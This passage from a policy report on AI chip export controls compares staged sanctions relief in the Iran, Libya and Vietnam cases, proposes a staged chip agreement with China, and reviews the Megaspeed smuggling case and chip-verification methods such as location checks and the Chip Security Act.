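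Russia and China treat the sanctions as void. In 2022 the UN secretary-general wrote that the deal had shown "a unity of purpose among participants" (United Nations, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*, 2022). But by August 2026 the Security Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees, because of the dispute over Iran (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). The following month the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The committee meant to oversee the sanctions could do little because Russia and China rejected its legitimacy (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

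The snapback had also revived a panel of experts to investigate violations, but Council members had to agree unanimously on whom to appoint, and for a year they didn't (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, the United States proposed renewing the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted yes, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the proposal. Russia's delegation said that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

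Under the deal, sanctions would return by default, but appointing experts to monitor them and renewing the experts' mandate still required agreement. Russia and China could therefore block enforcement even after losing the legal argument.

Western governments are looking for ways round this. France has suggested a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that several countries set up for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Washington was seeking a new multilateral body by 1 October. Such a team could publish evidence but couldn't make Russia or China act on it.

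It is hard to tell how much the restored UN sanctions have hurt Iran. They do not ban its oil exports, and American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage. Since the war began, it has been even harder to separate the effect of the UN sanctions from other causes.

### Did the deadline provoke the crisis?

One criticism of the deal's design is that the expiry date caused the confrontation of 2025. The timing supports this, since both attempts to use the snapback came less than two months before an expiry date, 59 days before in 2020 and 51 days before in 2025. By 2025, the Europeans had held the right to use the snapback for nearly ten years, and Iran had been breaching the deal for six of them.

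The Europeans also had good reason not to wait. Their power to restore the sanctions would expire for good on 18 October 2025, while sanctions restored before then would have no end date. Because the Council process took 30 days, the last safe day to start it was about 17 September. Russia was due to chair the Council in October, so the Europeans preferred to finish before then. The sanctions returned 18 days after the Cairo agreement, too soon for inspectors to learn whether Iran intended to honor it.

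The return of the UN resolutions then made inspections harder to restore. In a November resolution, the IAEA board asked the agency to report on Iran's compliance with both the six restored UN resolutions and its ordinary inspection duties. Iran, which considered the UN resolutions no longer in force, cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

Iran may have been preparing for the October 2025 deadline too. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60% was 182 kg in late October 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran defies international pressure, increasing stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium, U.N. says* (2024). It reached 441 kg less than eight months later. A bigger stock would have helped Iran bargain before the deadline, but the faster enrichment was also at least partly a response to the IAEA board's censure of Iran in November 2024.

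But the deadline can't explain most of what went wrong. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 because the United States had left the deal. The attacks of June 2025 ended inspections at the bombed sites two months before the Europeans acted, and Iran's law suspending cooperation also took effect before they did. Iran could have gained more time by accepting the European offer.

The deadline probably determined when the confrontation came and made the Cairo agreement end sooner. It also made the European governments' threat to restore sanctions believable, because they had an obvious reason to act before the date passed. Without a deadline, they might never have used their right to restore sanctions, while Iran kept enriching uranium.

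### What a chip agreement could copy

Resolution 2231 states that the deal sets no precedent for any other country. Others can still borrow its drafting, and four parts of it would be useful for controls on computing power.

The reversed default suits controls that several governments must restore together. The United States doesn't need one for its own rules, since the Affiliates Rule already returns by default. For chipmaking equipment, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree that if any of them reports a serious breach by China, all three countries' controls return after 30 days unless all three vote to continue the relief. Each would have to write this automatic return into its own law beforehand, because an agreement among three governments would not be binding in the way a Security Council resolution is. The default should also cover the monitoring body, so that its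 staff, budget and mandate continue unless everyone agrees to end them.

The agreement should define *standing to trigger* by naming the governments that can complain and stating whether they keep that right after leaving. A government could reasonably lose the right if it restores its own controls without using the dispute procedure. Under that rule, a president who abandoned a chip deal could not then use it to make the Dutch give up their sales as well. The agreement should also name someone to rule on a disputed complaint within the 30 days.

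For existing contracts, the American wind-down of 2018 is a better model than the UN clause. Chip rentals in South-East Asia typically run long enough that protecting every signed contract could leave a Chinese customer with its computing power until the 2030s. A fixed wind-down would shorten that period, but a 90-day wind-down after the full 65-day dispute process would still give the customer 155 days. On the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The agreement should therefore freeze new contracts and deliveries on the day of the complaint. It could still guarantee payment for chips and services already supplied.

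The expiry date should depend on a finding as well as the calendar. The Iran deal came close to doing this. Its eight-year stage of relief was to begin on a fixed date or when the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came earlier. That clause could therefore bring relief forward but not delay it past the fixed date. If a chip agreement used "whichever is later", the sender would not be forced to restore controls at once or lose the power to do so. The target would fear that the finding might never come, so it would want an independent body to make it.

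The comparison fails for what the restricted country has already produced. Iran could ship its enriched uranium abroad or dilute it, and inspectors could weigh what remained, but nobody can recall a trained model once its owner has copied it. Negotiators can therefore require a country to give up uranium it enriched before signing a nuclear deal, but they have to set a chip agreement's conditions on training before the chips arrive.

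## Relief in stages in Libya and Vietnam

Iran got most of its relief on a single day in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed its first nuclear steps. Libya and Vietnam got theirs in stages, over seven years for Libya and almost 25 for Vietnam. In both cases, one side usually took a limited step, and the other checked it and gave something limited in return.

### Libya from 1999 to 2006

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Three years later the United States and Britain accused two Libyan intelligence agents of the bombing. The two governments demanded that Libya hand the men over, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism. Libya refused, so the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales in 1992. In 1993 the Council froze some Libyan assets and banned exports of certain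 oil equipment. The United States had much broader sanctions of its own, and it also wanted Libya to stop developing nuclear and chemical weapons.

The steps in the table come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* and from *Dealing with a “Rogue State”*, an account by Schwartz, a State Department lawyer who took part.

| Date | What Libya did | Who checked | Relief | Could the sender undo it? |
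|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over the two suspects | The UN secretary-general reported their arrival | UN sanctions suspended | Yes, but not automatically |
| August–September 2003 | Accepted responsibility, renounced terrorism, funded compensation | The Security Council received a letter; a bank held the money | UN sanctions lifted | Only by a new resolution |
| January–February 2004 | Gave up nuclear and missile equipment | American and British experts removed it | Americans could travel to Libya; oil companies could discuss returning | Yes, by executive action |
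| March–April 2004 | Destroyed over 3,300 empty chemical bombs, gave up five long-range missiles | American officials and international inspectors | Most trade allowed | Yes, by executive action |
| September 2004 | Largely finished dismantling its weapons programmes | American and British experts | Remaining trade sanctions ended, frozen assets released | Sanctions yes, released money no |
| June 2006 | Gave assurances about terrorism | The president certified six months of good conduct; Congress had 45 days to review | Removed from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism | Only by a new listing |

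The condition for the 1999 suspension was easy to check. Sanctions would stop when the secretary-general reported that the two men had reached the Netherlands, where a Scottish court would try them. According to the United Nations (1999), they landed on 5 April, and the Council's members agreed that the conditions for suspension had been met.

Restoring the sanctions would have been harder. The Council had declared that it would end the suspension after 90 days if Libya had not met the other demands. Libya took more than four years to meet them, and the Council never restored the sanctions. Support for them was already failing before the suspension because the Organisation of African Unity had decided to defy the flight ban, so Washington and London were in effect trading away sanctions that were losing their value.

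The UN suspended its sanctions in return for good conduct on terrorism, but its demands did not cover Libya's weapons programmes, which grew during the suspension. Libya received two advanced centrifuges in 2000 and ordered 10,000 more. It then obtained a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. The suspension did not necessarily cause this growth, since *Libya's Nuclear Update* (Wisconsin Project, 2004) points out that Libya had made substantial progress under strict UN sanctions too.

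### Paying compensation in portions

The 2003 settlement tied Libya's payments to the stages of relief. Libya put $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each victim, into a Swiss account. Each family would get $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions and another $4 million when the United States lifted its own. The last $2 million would follow when the United States took Libya off its terrorism list.

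There was also a deadline, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Abstains as U.N. Lifts Libya Sanctions* (2003) describes. If Washington did not lift its sanctions within eight months, each family would get only $5 million in total, and Libya could take back

270 × $5 million = $1.35 billion

Each side apparently expected the deadline to put pressure on the other. According to Schwartz, Libya's representatives thought the families would want sanctions lifted so that they could collect the money. The families thought Libya would hurry to satisfy Washington before the deadline, after which they would have no reason to support relief. American officials had left the negotiation to the families' lawyers and were surprised to find American sanctions policy written into a private contract. They told the families that the contract would not affect the government's decisions.

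Libya paid the second portion after the United States released its frozen assets in September 2004, about four months after the original deadline. But the account expired before Washington took Libya off the terrorism list in 2006, and Libya refused to pay the last $2 million. The families had to wait for a wider settlement in 2008, under which Libya paid $1.5 billion for terrorism claims.

Dividing the payment therefore worked for the first 80% of the money. The last portion failed because its deadline was fixed, while the relief depended on a slow political decision in Washington. The parties could have avoided this by suspending the deadline whenever Libya had done its part and was waiting for an American decision.

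### Removing the weapons

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Within six weeks, American aircraft had carried away about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents. The equipment went to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to *Senate Hearing 108-496*. The American energy secretary said this shipment was about 5% of what the United States would eventually recover.

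The first American relief allowed oil companies that had left Libya in the 1980s to discuss going back, but not yet to pump oil. Libya could therefore see what it stood to gain before Washington had given much away.

Critics complained that Washington had moved too slowly. Libya had mostly finished dismantling its programmes by September 2004, yet it stayed on the terrorism list for another 21 months. Schwartz accepts that gradual relief helped win over a sceptical American public, but warns that sanctions lose their value as an incentive if a country complies and gets nothing.

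For chemical weapons, though, the relief came too early. In September 2004 an American official said the United States had verified "with reasonable certainty" that Libya had eliminated its weapons or arranged to do so. In 2007 Libya cancelled a contract with the United States for destroying chemical weapons, and it did not start destroying its mustard gas until October 2010, more than four years after the last major relief. After Libya's government fell in 2011, its successors reported two chemical stockpiles that the old government had never declared. International inspectors did not confirm the destruction of the last chemicals until January 2018.

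### Sanctions, force or secret talks?

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited force for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Cheney stressed that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced the decision days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Martin Indyk, who led secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, replied that Libya had offered to give up the programmes in May 1999, almost four years before the invasion of Iraq. American negotiators had insisted on settling the Lockerbie bombing case first, partly because the victims' families demanded it and partly because American intelligence agencies saw no urgent danger.

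Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, compared three periods of American policy. In the 1980s the Reagan administration used sanctions and bombing, and covertly tried to bring Gaddafi down. This failed. The 1986 air strikes strengthened him at home, and Libyan terrorism continued. In the 1990s the United States worked through the UN and asked Libya to change its policies. Libya moderated its support for terrorism but kept pursuing weapons. From 1999 American and British officials also negotiated directly with Libya in secret, and by the end of 2003 they had agreements on both terrorism and weapons.

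Their explanation has three parts. The demands have to be in proportion to the means, so a government should not seek to overthrow a regime with measures that can only change its policies. The target has to believe that it will be rewarded if, and only if, it makes concessions. It also has to believe that refusing will harm it. Libya's own situation mattered too. It needed American technology for its ageing oil fields, and the head of its national oil company had described searching junkyards for spare parts. Islamist opponents, including al-Qaeda, also threatened the regime.

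Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force contributed but was probably not the most important factor. Their conclusion is convincing for terrorism, where Libya's policy had been changing for a decade. The evidence on weapons is more mixed. Libya offered to give them up in 1999 but was still importing centrifuge parts in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities stopped a shipment. By then Libya's oil income was about twice what it had been in 1998, so economic pressure had eased. The interception, and possibly the war in Iraq, may have turned a vague offer into a real one.

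### What happened in 2011

In February 2011 an uprising began in Libya, and Gaddafi's forces tried to crush it. On 26 February the Security Council voted unanimously for an arms embargo and for financial and travel restrictions on members of the regime, and on 17 March it authorised the use of force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces until October, when rebels killed him.

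The Council had ended its earlier sanctions in 2003, with no snapback like the one in the Iran deal. It still agreed on new sanctions within two weeks of the first protests because none of the five permanent members objected. A government that gives up its power to restore sanctions automatically can therefore sometimes get them back quickly, but only if the other governments involved agree at the time.

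The new sanctions had nothing to do with Libya's disarmament. But five years before the uprising, Jentleson and Whytock had written that repeated promises to seek "policy change not regime change" were crucial to the agreement. Libyan negotiators had asked for such assurances at almost every stage. Western governments said they intervened in 2011 to protect civilians. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi, even if that meant more harm to Libyans. Whatever their aim, some of the governments that had negotiated with Gaddafi helped his enemies, and he was dead eight years after giving up his nuclear programme.

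In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to weaken the country before attacking it. According to Common Dreams (2013), Iranian hard-liners were citing Libya to argue against nuclear concessions before talks in Kazakhstan. In 2018 John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea. North Korean officials reacted so angrily that President Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un, although the two met in June as planned.

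Libya's fate gave opponents of disarmament a better argument, but it didn't make agreements impossible. Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement seven months after the talks in Kazakhstan. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's later death can't explain why it built them.

Libya could not take back the centrifuges it had sent to Tennessee. For a chip agreement, this is a reason to ask for commitments that the target can withdraw if the sender breaks its word. If the United States stopped supplying chips, China could immediately stop admitting inspectors to its data centres or lift a limit on training.

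### Vietnam from 1991 to 2016

When the Cold War ended, the United States still had no diplomatic relations with Vietnam and banned almost all trade with it. The two main disputes were over Cambodia, which Vietnam had invaded in 1978, and the more than 2,000 Americans still missing from the Vietnam War. Vietnam said it had withdrawn its troops from Cambodia by 1989, but there was still no peace settlement.

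In April 1991 the first Bush administration gave Vietnam a "roadmap" with four phases. For each phase it described what Vietnam should do about Cambodia and the missing Americans, and what the United States would do in return. Vietnam never formally accepted the roadmap, but both governments broadly followed it.

| Date | What Vietnam did | Who checked | Relief | Could the sender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
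| October 1991–April 1992 | Signed the Cambodian peace agreement | A UN mission in Cambodia | Organised travel, telephone links and sales of basic goods allowed | Yes, by executive action |
| 1992–93 | Opened archives and expanded joint searches | American search teams | American firms could sign contracts to carry out later; Washington stopped opposing international loans | Contracts yes, loans already paid no |
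| February 1994 | Helped to resolve more cases of missing men | American search teams | Trade embargo ended | Yes, by a new order |
| July 1995 | Continued the searches | American search teams and visiting officials | Diplomatic relations | Yes, at a high political cost |
| March 1998 | Made emigration easier | American officials interviewed emigrants | First yearly waiver, opening access to American export finance | It lapsed unless the president renewed it |
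| December 2001 | Agreed to open its markets | Both governments, under a trade agreement | Normal tariffs, renewed yearly | They depended on the yearly waiver |
| December 2006 | Completed negotiations to join the World Trade Organization | The organisation's members | Permanent normal trade | Only by a new law |
| October 2014 | Made some progress on human rights | The State Department | Sales of weapons for maritime security allowed | Yes, by refusing licences |
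| May 2016 | Strengthened its partnership with the United States | No specific test | Arms embargo ended | Yes, by refusing licences |

Americans took part in the searches, so they could see for themselves how far Vietnam was cooperating. From 1988, joint US-Vietnamese teams interviewed villagers and dug at crash sites. In 1991 the United States opened an office in Hanoi for this work, four years before it had an embassy there. The US military kept a list of men who had last been seen alive, or whose fate Vietnam seemed likely to know. When President Clinton lifted the embargo, he said the number of these cases had fallen from 135 to 73 since he took office.

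The roadmap asked Vietnam for the fullest possible accounting of missing Americans, since a complete one would have been impossible, and this standard left room for argument. Groups representing families of the missing opposed lifting the embargo and said Vietnam was still hiding information. American companies wanted to compete with Asian and European rivals that were already in the country. A Senate committee whose members included the veterans John Kerry and John McCain had found no compelling evidence that any American was still alive in captivity. In January 1994 the Senate voted 62 to 38 to urge Clinton to end the embargo, and he did so a week later.

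### The yearly waiver

The Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of a 1974 trade law, denied normal trade relations to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive it for a year at a time. Congress could reject a renewal by resolution, but the president could veto that resolution, so opponents of a renewal usually needed two-thirds of both houses to block it.

Clinton first waived the amendment for Vietnam in March 1998. The waiver let American government agencies finance and insure business there, but it didn't lower tariffs because the two countries still had no trade agreement. Normal tariffs came with the trade agreement in December 2001, and they also depended on the waiver.

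Every summer from 1998 to 2002, the House of Representatives voted on whether to reject the renewal. In 1998, 163 members voted to reject it, but only 91 did in 2002. The need for yearly renewal did not deter most traders, as American imports from Vietnam grew from about $1 billion in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2006, the year Congress made normal trade permanent.

The arrangement was still only mildly reversible. Relief lapsed unless the president renewed it, which he always did, and as trade grew, ending it would have done more harm. The yearly vote probably mattered more as a regular occasion for critics to raise emigration and human rights. It would have been poorly suited to responding to a sudden breach, since the formal decision came only once a year.

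### Vietnam's position in 2026

Vietnam could buy American weapons from 2016, but it did not get equal treatment for advanced technology. In early 2026 it was still in Country Groups D:1, which covers national security concerns, and D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

Vietnam's leader, To Lam, met Trump at the White House on 20 February 2026. According to The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026), Vietnam's government announced that Trump would tell the relevant agencies to remove the country from the list soon. The US-ASEAN Business Council (2026) more cautiously wrote that agencies would consider removal. It also counted $37.2 billion in preliminary business agreements from the visit.

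In June, Vietnam was still asking the United States to remove it from both groups and to end an investigation of its intellectual property practices, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026). Removal became more important in November because the new American rule, besides limiting rented computing, restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to all countries in group D:1, according to Morrison Foerster. If BIS has kept Vietnam in that group, a Vietnamese data centre now needs an American licence for these chips, ten years after its government became eligible for American weapons.

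Cambodia is now in a similar position. The United States ended its arms embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, citing cooperation on defence and transnational crime. BIS removed it from the arms-embargo group, D:5, in February 2026 but left it in D:1, according to Khaosod English's *US removes Cambodia from arms-embargo country list* (2026). The United Arab Emirates received more relief in July 2026, when BIS moved it from two restricted groups to a favoured one but reserved advanced chips for approved organisations, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

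The Cambodian case also shows a problem with using one list for several purposes. The November rule on rented computing applies to customers headquartered in D:5 countries. When the United States ended its arms embargo on Cambodia, it therefore put Cambodian companies outside the scope of this AI rule before the rule existed. If it ended its embargo on China and removed China from D:5, Chinese companies abroad would also escape some chip controls, unless BIS rewrote those controls first. Direct shipments to China would still need licences because China is also in D:1. A government that wants to relax arms and chip controls separately should keep separate lists for them.

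### How the two cases compare

In both cases early relief was limited and easy to withdraw. American companies could sign contracts for business in Vietnam that would take effect when the embargo ended, and oil companies could talk to Libya before they were allowed to work there. These permissions also gave American firms a reason to support further relief.

Relief for security goods generally came late. The United States ended its arms embargo on Vietnam 21 years after the two countries established diplomatic relations, having first allowed only weapons for patrolling the sea. It kept its terrorism-related ban on arms sales to Libya until 2006. The European Union moved faster, ending its arms embargo on Libya in October 2004, partly because southern European governments wanted help stopping migrants. One country's decision to lift restrictions late has less effect if its allies start selling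 earlier.

Domestic groups also influenced the order and pace. The Lockerbie families helped to put the bombing ahead of weapons in the talks with Libya, which may have delayed progress on disarmament by four years. In June 2004 some families urged Washington to lift sanctions, but in 2006 another family group bought a newspaper advertisement accusing Bush of betrayal. The equivalent groups for chips include Nvidia, members of Congress who want a technological lead, and American AI companies that compete for the same chips. None of them has the moral standing of a bereaved family, but Nvidia has a much larger financial interest in relief than the families did.

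Libya and Vietnam are only two cases, and both were included because relief went through, so they are weak evidence that staged relief works. The United States and North Korea also agreed on small, paired steps in 1994. North Korea froze its known reactors under inspection, while the United States and its partners supplied fuel oil and began building two safer reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

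Other conditions may explain the successes. Vietnam and Libya had both lost Soviet support and wanted Western investment. By 2016 Vietnam and the United States also shared a concern about China's power at sea, which contributed at least as much to the end of the arms embargo as anything Vietnam had done about human rights. Relief in that case came from better relations rather than a specific act that could be verified, so it would be a poor precedent for a chip control based on military risk.

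### An order of release for chips

The most useful lesson from these cases is to begin with the relief that would leave the recipient with the least if restrictions were restored. For computing power, that suggests the following order.

| Stage | Released | Needed first | What the target keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission to negotiate contracts that depend on later licences | A declaration of large data centres | Nothing that computes |
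| 2 | Rented chips for running finished models | Good inspections of declared sites | Results already produced |
| 3 | Rented chips for training, with a limit on operations | A clean record in stage 2 | Models already trained |
| 4 | Older chips, in quarterly lots | Most chips found where they should be, and none at weapons laboratories | Delivered chips and trained models |
| 5 | Chipmaking tools, if at all | A long record and an agreement with allies on restoring controls | Machines that go on making chips |

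The sender could also copy the Libyan account by dividing delivery and payment. A buyer might pay for a year's chips in advance, with the money held in a neutral bank and the chips in a warehouse outside the buyer's country. Each quarter, if an inspection found no breach, the buyer would receive one lot of chips and the seller would receive the matching payment. After a breach, the sale would end, the seller would keep the remaining chips and the buyer would get back the remaining money, so neither would have to trust the other with the whole amount.

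The timetable needs more care than the order. Suppose each move to a new stage requires four good quarters in a row, as in the earlier example of two thresholds. A country that keeps its promises and passes 90% of inspections would wait about 5.2 quarters for each move. Four moves would take

4 × 5.2 ≈ 21 quarters

or more than five years. If software improves threefold a year, a fixed amount of computing power would do 3⁵ = 243 times as much work after five years. Any limit in the agreement would be badly out of date.

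The sender could require only two good quarters in a row before each rental stage, because it can easily reverse those stages, and four before chips and tools. The honest country would then wait about 2.3 quarters for each rental stage and 15 quarters in all. A country that passes only half its inspections would wait about 6 quarters for each rental stage and 30 for each later stage. The agreement should still recalculate its limits every year, because the effect of a fixed compute limit changes over time. Vietnam's negotiators could take 25 years because an embargo on ordinary trade has much the same effect in its tenth year as in its first.

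China also has more leverage over the United States than Libya or Vietnam had. Those two countries needed American relief far more than the United States needed anything from them. China can make some of its own chips, and if Washington held back relief for 21 months after China had met its conditions, as it did with Libya, Beijing could respond by withholding minerals. An agreement with China should therefore set a deadline for the United States too, such as 60 days after a successful inspection to approve the next lot or publish specific reasons for refusing it.

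## Checking that conditions are kept

A deadline that starts with a successful inspection is of little use until both governments agree on what inspectors have to find. When chips are sold with conditions, inspectors need to find out where the chips are, who uses them, how much computing each user gets and what the users do with it. Most of the attention has gone to location, which is the easiest to check. What users do with the computing matters most for the military risk, but it is the hardest to check.

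| Question | Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Shipment and inventory records | In use, but easy to falsify |
| | Location checks based on signal delay | Working software, voluntary |
| | Visits to the data centre | In use, with few inspectors |
| Who uses them? | Checks on customers and their owners | In use, weak against front companies |
| How much does each user get? | Cloud billing records | In use, but only the provider sees them |
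| | Power and network monitoring | Meters exist; using them to verify an agreement is a proposal |
| What for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | In use |
| | Rerunning part of a training record | Research prototypes |

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for methods that could be working within about a year. To check how chips are used, the report suggests comparing what a customer declares with public records of its business. This can't show what a chip is running, but it can identify a buyer whose business makes the purchase implausible. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

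### What the Megaspeed inquiry has established

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the November scandal, started in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed acquired more than 136,000 GPUs for $4.6–4.8 billion. Internal records described in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) list $13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware. The $13.3 billion figure may include resales or equipment that never arrived.

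A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), gives the timeline of the investigation. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

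Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. An unnamed official quoted in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) said police found racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no GPUs. The official said investigators believe much of the company's hardware passed through Indonesia to China.

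The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges on 8 December against three men for conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that one of them allegedly arranged for a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, that would be at least 8,000 chips. The server maker had already put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, so the front company would have been a way around that hold. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) also reports an allegation that the conspirators showed American inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to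 China.

The wider case covers about $2.5 billion of servers. At about $35,000 a chip, the average price Megaspeed reportedly paid, that is about 70,000 chips, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of all chips smuggled into China.

These allegations have not gone to trial. One man charged earlier in the case has signed a plea agreement, another has pleaded not guilty, and two are at large. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), the charges do not allege direct involvement by Nvidia or its chief executive. It is still unknown how many of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips reached China.

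If the dummy-server allegation is true, the inspectors were probably counting boxes. They could instead switch on a random sample of servers and have each chip sign a message with its built-in key, which a replica can't do. If 1% of the servers at a site were fakes, a sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Records are more useful when somebody else can check them. In November a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 72 of them according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026), turned up in Shanghai. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the equipment to Malaysia. Gigabyte's record showed which customer to question, but only after the chips had reached China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities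 have also hidden tracking devices in some risky shipments. A device in the packaging can't track a server after it has been unpacked.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check works by timing. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with its own key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

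distance ≤ 200 km × milliseconds / 2

If a chip licensed for Johor answers a landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 km of that server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, or 25 even at the full speed of light. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

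IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged in 2024 that this was the most promising method and much harder to fake than satellite positioning. Researchers have since demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total of $2.5–12.5 million a year is less than the price of 400 chips.

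The check doesn't work on a chip that is switched off, so it misses most of the journey from factory to data centre, when smugglers tend to act. Burga argues that a chip that stops replying is itself a warning. This helps investigators if they have time to distinguish smuggled chips from those in storage or under repair. If 0.1% of a million chips were offline for legitimate reasons on a given day, investigators would have to rule out 1,000 chips.

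Location checks are also imprecise. Tang and Tran put their precision at a few hundred miles in early demonstrations. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in China or in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. Inside China, a check could confirm that an H200 was somewhere near Shanghai, as its licence allowed, but not whether it was in Alibaba's data centre or a military institute across the city. Location checks are therefore mainly useful for policing other countries, and would do little to verify the conditions of sales to China itself.

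Nvidia now has its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. Mollman and Feldman report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that the company had developed and deployed it, but that some customers or countries might not accept it. In February, Nvidia's location software could report which country a chip was in but could not disable the chip. The software seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, which would exclude the H200s that BIS licenses for China.

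*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining these checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it is resold, and having a certified third party run the landmarks. According to the report, the system should produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but its shortcomings have received too little attention.

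### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The bill's first version gave companies 180 days to comply. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to impose the requirement, and to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. Attestations are the weakest, because a company that hides chips can also sign a false statement.

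Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. The dummy-server allegation supports this objection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, which Nvidia did not confirm. But Huang testified that Nvidia has deployed location checks, so they are hard to call infeasible, and cost and accuracy are better grounds for objecting.

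The act is one of three chip bills that senators want to attach to this year's defence bill. If it passes this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. It would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a country, so it would probably not cover those already in foreign data centres unless their owners moved them.

### Who is using the chips, and for what

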